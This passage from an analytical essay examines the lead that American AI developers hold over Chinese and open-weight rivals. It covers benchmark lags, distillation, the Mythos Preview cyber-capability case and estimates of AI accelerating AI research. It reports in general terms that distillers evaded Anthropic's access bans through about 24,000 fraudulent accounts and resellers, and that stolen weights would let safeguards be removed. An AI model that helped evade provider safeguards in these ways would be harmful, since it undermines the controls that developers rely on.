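Anthropic and OpenAI were too close to separate. Behind them, American and Chinese companies were mixed together, so the American lead over China at that point came from Anthropic and OpenAI alone. The table probably understates Google's position, because the Flash models are Google's smaller ones.

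The lead has kept changing hands so far, which would be less likely if being ahead already made the next advance much easier. Anthropic may be starting to pull away, however. scaling01 estimated in July that Anthropic's best score was rising by 18 points a year, or 25 with Mythos Preview included, compared with 14 for OpenAI. These estimates depend on only a few releases, and one strong model from a rival could change the comparison.

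### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's two figures for the gap in early 2026, four months and 8 points, seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from the way Epoch AI treats uncertainty. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of these runs, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. An open-weight model can count as level even when it is probably a few points worse. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rises from four months to six. The frontier also advances in uneven steps, so a gain of 8 points can take more or less time than the trend implies. This could account for the remaining month.

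The generous rule is reasonable for deciding whether a follower might have caught up, but six or seven months is a better estimate of how far behind it probably is.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public tests but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones, whose questions are at least partly secret. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there could lower the scores and explain some of the difference.

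CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern within a single model. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97%, a few points below GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek based its estimate of a two-month lag on benchmarks where V4 Pro did well. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models from April and May 2026 on coding, but on CAISI's unpublished test GLM-5.2 did much worse than an Anthropic model from February.

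Kimi K3's results also depend heavily on who picks the tests. Moonshot published 35 benchmark comparisons, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's newest model on 19. scaling01 notes that they included no security tests and little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed a model from seven months earlier.

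In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. They find that in each new era, open-weight models take half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began the era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current era.

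Three eras are very few data points, and the halving depends on which model is chosen to begin each one. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks. The frontier has also advanced by the time open-weight models match the first model of an era. Over this era, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average, so a four-month lag is two or three releases.

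### The 2024 acceleration as a test

Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around April 2024. The top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards, a roughly 90% faster pace. The 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI compares older models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and finds that the pace rose from 6 to 14 points a year.

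If followers stay the same number of months behind while the pace nearly doubles, the gap in points should nearly double too. We can check this by applying the one-point rule that Epoch AI uses for China to its September 2026 scores. For each day, the rule finds the newest frontier model that the best Chinese model had matched. The averages are:

| Period | Lag, in months | Gap, in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
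| January to early June 2024 | At least 12 | 8.5 |
| Early June to December 2024 | 11 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 6 | 5.4 |
| January to August 2026 | 7 | 8.2 |

The lag in months fell by almost half, and the gap in points was about the same at the end as at the start. If Chinese developers had stayed 12 months behind, the acceleration would have widened the gap to about 14 points.

The gap in months appears to have fallen more than it did. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the frontier rose by only 0.3 points because nobody released a model much better than GPT-4, so a Chinese model three points behind could count as 14 months behind. The gap in points doesn't have this problem, but it was already shrinking before April 2024. The best Chinese model was about 14 points behind GPT-4 in late September 2023 and 9 points behind in early November, so Chinese companies would probably have kept catching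 up for a while even without an acceleration.

The test also offers only limited reassurance about the future. The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which other developers soon learned to build. DeepSeek's R1 passed OpenAI's first reasoning models on the ECI after only four months. This is good evidence that a lead need not grow when followers can copy the cause of an acceleration. They might not be able to copy it if progress sped up because the leader had better AI systems for doing research and kept them to itself.

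Since 2025, the followers' lag has grown from six months to seven, and the gap from 5.4 points to 8.2. The analysis of 17 benchmarks also found that the lag of open-weight models had been growing since January 2025 on both public and private tests. Kimi K3 then reversed much of the increase in the points gap in a single day. With swings this large, we can't tell from a year and a half of data whether leads have started to compound.

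### What the scores leave out

The developer with the highest public score may not have the best model. In early March 2026, Anthropic's best public model was more than three points behind OpenAI's. But Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. It was probably better than any public model at the time. OpenAI may have had a comparable unreleased model, since it released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later.

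The delay between training and release has varied a lot. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If a leader holds a model back for 114 days and a follower releases its own immediately, a four-month gap between the releases means the follower finished training almost eight months after the leader. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3's apparent success was partly due to American companies holding back their strongest models while the rules for releasing them were unclear.

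Private tests reduce but don't remove the problem of models trained to do well on benchmarks. Developers can still train on the kinds of task that are easy to score, and much real work is hard to score. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may have beaten it on the benchmarks they selected.

The most important missing measurement for a compounding lead is how much each model speeds up AI research. The ECI doesn't measure this directly, and Kimi K3's other results give mixed evidence. Kimi K3 matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently, which would directly help a research team. Its weaker results on very hard mathematics problems suggest that it might be less useful for other parts of AI research.

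Cunningham and colleagues put the gain in research productivity at 9% per ECI point, which is probably too high. At that rate, an 8-point advantage would roughly double a developer's research productivity, and a 5-point advantage would raise it by about half. An unreleased model would increase the leader's advantage further. The gap would be smaller if followers' researchers could use the leader's public models instead of their own.

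The number of copies a developer can run also matters, because eight copies that can share an eight-hour job may finish it in an hour. American companies have far more chips, but Chinese models are often cheaper to run. At listed prices, UK AISI's long network attack cost about $85 per attempt with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A follower could run about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. That could make up for a lower success rate on tasks where successes are easy to recognise, but not on tasks that V4 Pro can't do at all.

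## How followers catch up, and what a leader can withhold

Chinese developers have stayed roughly seven months behind the American frontier while using a fraction of the leaders' compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

A follower can try to make up for this by inventing better methods, copying the leader's, training on the output of the leader's models, hiring its staff, stealing its secrets or finding more chips. Epoch AI points out that these steps narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. For example, a new algorithm that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

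### Inventing and copying

A shortage of compute can make researchers inventive. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts, and a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, that uses less compute. Companies with much larger training runs may be more cautious, because a risky idea that fails costs them more.

But testing ideas also takes compute, and developers spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions help more at larger scale. One is the Transformer, which came from Google and underlies nearly all of today's language models. Reasoning models came from OpenAI. Epoch AI suspects that, if anything, companies with more compute innovate faster. That is a problem for followers, because copying can at most bring them level with the leader.

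Copying has worked better. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, but revealed only the outline of how it worked. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, without knowing AlphaFold 2's detailed design or training methods. RoseTTAFold came close but was still clearly less accurate, scoring about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. It probably used about half as much compute.

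Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that went into o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so these delays understate its lead.

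In both cases, knowing that something was possible helped followers a lot. They could put all their effort into an approach they knew would work, while the leader also had to try approaches that failed.

Copying still takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. Leaders copy followers too. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and models, so an American company can adopt DeepSeek's ideas more easily than DeepSeek can adopt the American company's.

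### Staff and stolen secrets

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and that many AI specialists change employers often. A confidentiality agreement may stop them from sharing specific secrets, but not from using their general skill and experience.

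Leaders probably gain more talent from staff moves than they lose. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. But a researcher who leaves can explain the company's secrets to a rival, even if the company hires two better researchers. Staff moves may therefore do more to keep the American companies close to one another in capability than to help China catch up.

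Of the ways to catch up, theft most clearly favours followers, because the leader has more worth stealing. Abiri gives two examples from 2023. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online and became the basis for many others, and a breach at OpenAI exposed details of its internal AI work. Neither gave a rival the trained parameters, or *weights*, of a leading model. A follower that stole such weights could run the model as often as its chips allowed, remove the safeguards and train its own models on the output without the leader noticing.

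### What distillation can transfer

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The term originally had a narrower meaning: training the weaker model to match the probabilities the stronger one assigns to every possible next word. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, developers now usually train on the stronger model's answers, which requires only the access any customer has.

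DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence on how well this works when it distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. Epoch AI reports these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
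| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA consists of very hard science questions. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, so the largest Qwen model in the table needs almost as much computation for each word despite having far fewer parameters.

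How much distillation appears to help depends on the test. The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH, but only about a third of its score on AIME. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, it does only slightly better than random guessing. Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute distillation saved also vary by test. A distilled model needed several times less compute in *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training, to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score.

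Distillation seems to reduce the resources needed several-fold across a wide range of tasks. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat comparable models after training on six times fewer tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI calls all of this evidence patchy.

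Distillation also can't replace the rest of a training programme. Reasoning models usually need large-scale reinforcement learning on varied tasks, and a follower has to build the software for that and pay for the compute. A model trained on the leader's answers may do well on the kinds of question in its training data and poorly on others.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

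The three campaigns were very different in size. Epoch AI's essay uses an estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give these amounts of training data:

| Developer | Exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so this data probably wasn't a large part of the company's training, but it may have been unusually useful. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria. Developers need a grader for reinforcement learning, so a follower can get help with that stage too.

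MiniMax's campaign was large enough to matter much more, and it shows how quickly a follower can react. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic concludes that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and this conclusion helps it explain why Chinese models have done so well despite those restrictions. The number of accounts it reports is plausible, but it doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without those accounts.

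*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, an essay from June 2026, accepts that a stronger model's outputs are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason. But it denies that distillation is the main source of Chinese progress, and expects that progress to continue without slowing much if American companies cut off access. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback, mainly for independent developers. Large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

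Followers can also learn from one another. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so followers have less need for Claude or GPT. Some Western developers already use them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. It could do this legally, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit developers from using their models' outputs this way. But open-weight teachers are some months behind the frontier, so they help the weaker followers more than the strongest one.

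The dispute resumed in July over Kimi K3. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it. If Kratsios meant Claude Fable 5, the timing limits how much Moonshot could have gained. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect the outputs and train on them. It could have improved a nearly finished model in that time, but could hardly have built one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models over a much longer period.

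### Is it enough to cover a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI doubts that inventions or copying favour followers by much. It thinks distillation narrows the gap by a factor of several, but less than ten. It allows for exceptions if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

Abiri, by contrast, concludes that leads in AI last only months, even for a country with far more compute and money, and that countries shouldn't give up safety rules to gain one. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Over 2024, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU,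 a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH.

The test scores exaggerate how much China caught up, because by the end of 2024 the best models from both countries were close to the maximum on MMLU, which left little room for a gap. Abiri also cites the falling cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 two years later. A follower can therefore reach an old level of capability much more cheaply, but the leader benefits from the same savings when it trains its next model.

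Still, a tenfold advantage in compute has produced a surprisingly short lead. Davidson and Houlden put recent growth in effective compute at tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good software would be a year behind. A seven-month lag implies only about a fourfold difference in effective compute, so Chinese developers would have made up a factor of two to three through distillation, copying and better use of their chips. This calculation is rough, partly because the tenfold advantage is in whole compute budgets, and the difference between the best individual models may be smaller.

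On these numbers, Epoch AI and Abiri could both be right about the past. Followers haven't made up for the whole gap, but the remainder has equaled only months of progress at the recent pace.

The gap in compute may also grow. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold Chinese companies back. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying it may be widening. Chinese companies can add to their supply by renting chips abroad or smuggling them. According to Quartz, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. After a few years, Chinese factories might supply enough chips to narrow the compute gap.

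### Using the leader's model to build the next one

A leader whose AI models are the best at AI research should make faster progress, but it usually sells access to those models. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If it then sells access to GPT-8, a follower could use it to build its own version of GPT-9. The follower would have skipped two rounds of research that OpenAI had to pay for, and might finish before OpenAI does.

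A follower with much less compute seems unlikely to finish first, because it could run fewer copies of GPT-8 and fewer experiments. GPT-8 also wouldn't necessarily give it access to OpenAI's unpublished methods, and OpenAI would have started using the model earlier. But if everyone can rent the best AI researcher, having built it does little to widen the leader's advantage, even if the follower never overtakes OpenAI.

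The leader can avoid this by keeping its best model for itself and selling a weaker general model, a very capable model that does only one kind of work, or products its AI has designed. If it needs most of its chips for its own research anyway, it could instead sell limited access to its best model. It could also hide the parts of the output that are most useful for training. OpenAI already hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering, partly for this reason.

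Banning competitors from using a model is less effective than not selling it. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts show that a ban is hard to enforce even against distillation, which Anthropic can recognise from huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill. Ordinary use is harder to detect, because an engineer at a rival company who asks Claude to fix training code looks like any other programmer.

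Delaying sales may be enough for the leader. If it uses every new model for four months before selling it, followers always do their research with AI that is at least four months older than the leader's. The faster AI improves, the more this matters. But the delay is expensive, because sales help pay for compute, and it gains the leader little if another company is selling something just as good.

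### Which channels survive

If a leader keeps its best model internal, followers can no longer distil it or use it for research. They can still distil older models and open-weight ones, which helps them reach the level of those models but does little to close the remaining gap with the leader.

Withholding a model makes copying it harder but doesn't stop it. The RoseTTAFold team never had AlphaFold 2 to experiment with and needed only an impressive result and an outline of the design. A leader that wanted to prevent copying would have to hide its results as well, which is difficult for a company that has to impress investors and customers.

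Staff would continue to move between developers, at least while people still understand the leader's methods. A follower's own inventions and chip supply don't depend on the leader's sales, but neither currently favours followers.

Theft is therefore the follower's best remaining way to catch up with a secretive leader. Withholding a model also gives followers more reason to steal it, since they can no longer get anything similar legally. A leader that stops selling its best models but doesn't improve its security may give up the revenue and still lose its lead.

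### Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried a partial version of this with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, to find and fix flaws in their software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with more than 40 others, so the restriction didn't exclude every competitor. On 9 June, Anthropic launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as a version for general use with strict limits. A model of this class therefore reached the general market nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced and 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it.

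Mythos Preview was far enough ahead to make this a useful test. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, and estimates that the improvement would have taken more than eight months at the previous pace. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 computer security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Most of the advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

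OpenAI caught up in general capability almost at once. It released GPT-5.5 Pro later in April, and the model's current score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is about the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. OpenAI must have done most of that work before Mythos Preview was announced, so its speed reflects how close the two companies already were and is very little evidence about copying.

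In computer security, OpenAI was further behind. Some early comparisons that found GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview used an early version of Anthropic's model or tests too easy to tell the two apart. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend, four months behind the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the British AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

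UK AISI / CAISI reported that by 23 July, four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack, and the best had succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. At least one model on the market was therefore as good as Mythos Preview on this test within 15 weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. Anthropic's Fable 5 may have been one of the four, so this doesn't prove that a rival had caught up.

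Open-weight developers took longer. In July, UK AISI estimated that they were four to seven months behind, but warned that this estimate didn't predict whether they would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and had promised to publish its weights on 4 November. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equally good in three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level.

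| Starting point | Until Kimi K3.1 Pro's release | Until its weights were due |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview, 24 February | 8 months | 8⅓ months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | 6½ months | 7 months |
| Anthropic launches Mythos 5, 9 June | 4½ months | 5 months |

Mythos 5 is only modestly better at these tasks than Mythos Preview, so seven months is a fair estimate of how long it took for a model with similar skills to become publicly downloadable. That is faster than past trends implied. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, they would have caught up after 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. Uncertainty about how far ahead Mythos Preview was could account for much of the difference, and three simulated networks are a small sample. But these results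 show no sign that such a large jump left followers unable to keep up.

It is harder to say whether withholding slowed them down, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it did. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks in July but scored 32% on a test of writing cyberattacks, compared with 76% for the best American models. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests of this kind, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, it would have had many examples of good programming but few of serious hacking.

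This is plausible, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is the whole explanation. First, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks. Its hacking skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently, so a follower whose model was equally good at those things might not need examples of attacks. Second, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and the new version appeared only three months later. If the safeguards kept something essential from Moonshot, the company replaced it quickly and without training a new model from scratch.

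This case doesn't show what would happen if a leader withheld its models for much longer, because Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5, with or without permission, for most of the seven months. If Anthropic had never sold a model of this class, Moonshot might have taken longer, but OpenAI would still have been selling one with similar general capability from late April. To keep that level of capability from followers, a company would need its closest rival to withhold its model too.

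## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A company that keeps its best model to itself pulls further ahead only if the model speeds up its research significantly more than rivals' own models speed up theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on AI-assisted research in 2026. Many of these figures measure how much researchers use AI or how much code it writes, and both can rise a lot without research getting much faster.

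### Code and staff estimates

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which The Next Web summarised in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into production, up from a few per cent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output.

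The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of speed, because a company whose AI wrote all its code would gain little if staff took as long to check the code as to write it. The share also depends on what is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive claimed an earlier figure of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged code was more like 50%, and came close to 90% only if throwaway scripts were included.

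Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Even eight times as much good code wouldn't make research eight times as fast, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if this other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much extra code faster coding can produce. In that case, an engineer who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output, even if coding took no time.

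An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, perhaps to test ideas they would once have just thought through or dropped. If code can partly replace other work in this way, and the two matter equally, the formula economists usually use makes research output proportional to the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code would then mean about 2.8 times as much research.

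Staff estimates have a different problem because people are bad at judging their own speed. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment in which 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust polls. In May, METR (2026) gave it as one reason to treat a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report as weak evidence, along with the survey's small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Nobody has a good replacement for the 2025 experiment, partly because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

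### What agents can do alone

In July 2026, METR (2026) ran a test that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own work. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Human contributors need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400, to make the training 1% faster. METR gave AI agents the same problem and looked for the budget above which humans were better value than the agents.

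GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their results. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements. Even so, people became better value than the agents at a budget of $3,000 or less, which is enough for an improvement of slightly more than 1%. METR concluded that agents working alone weren't having a dramatic effect on this kind of research.

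The contest involves a far smaller model than the ones companies sell, though at least one method that people invented for it has since spread widely. The more important limitation is that METR didn't test people and AI working together, which could be much more productive than either alone.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When METR assessed Anthropic that autumn, it instead looked at how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

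Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR had only restricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

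| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Growth in AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in AECI scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

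METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That puts Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which they helped produce. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, an effect this large had less than a 4% chance of appearing by November.

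Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Seeing it might not show whether the figure is right, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

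### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a doubling of progress would require a much larger change in how quickly researchers work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through more chips and better software, and AI researchers speed up only the software. To double the overall growth rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before if it used to supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if it used to supply two thirds.

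Improving the software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, the pace of research rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures. The requirement rises to perhaps ten times after several months, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

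Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to the tenfold estimate. By the same arithmetic, the fourfold gain in the March poll would have made overall progress only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, even without accounting for discoveries getting harder. Cotra stresses that the tenfold estimate could be well off in either direction. If experiments matter more than labour, the increase in labour would need to be even larger.

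### Has compounding begun?

Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast without its progress compounding, since a useful new tool might raise the pace once and leave it there.

After METR's assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the scores look more like a single step up in the rate of improvement. Anthropic's public models improved at a roughly constant rate until late 2025 and at about twice that rate afterwards. OpenAI had a similar break in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. On this view, Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, and its acceleration would then be a follower catching up rather than a sign of a compounding lead.

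METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, well before its own break in trend, though it might have scaled up the method only later. The argument is less able to explain why progress is still fast a year later. Cotra argues that sustaining even a steady doubled pace takes more and more labour as discoveries get harder. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to hold that pace.

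The staff estimates provide a rough test of whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress. If productivity rose from four times the old level in March to 12 times in the autumn, it tripled in about seven months. At the rates scaling01 estimated, Anthropic's models would have gained 10 to 15 ECI points in that time, so productivity rose by roughly 8% to 11% per point. That is about the same as the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from earlier reports, and below the 15% they think a self-sustaining acceleration needs. This is weak evidence because the two staff estimates may not be comparable, but it doesn't suggest that such an acceleration has already begun.

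Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar view by examining the parts of the feedback loop separately. Better models have added far more research labour than Davidson expected. That labour has had a large effect, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute makes extra researchers useless, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

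### Time horizons and judgement

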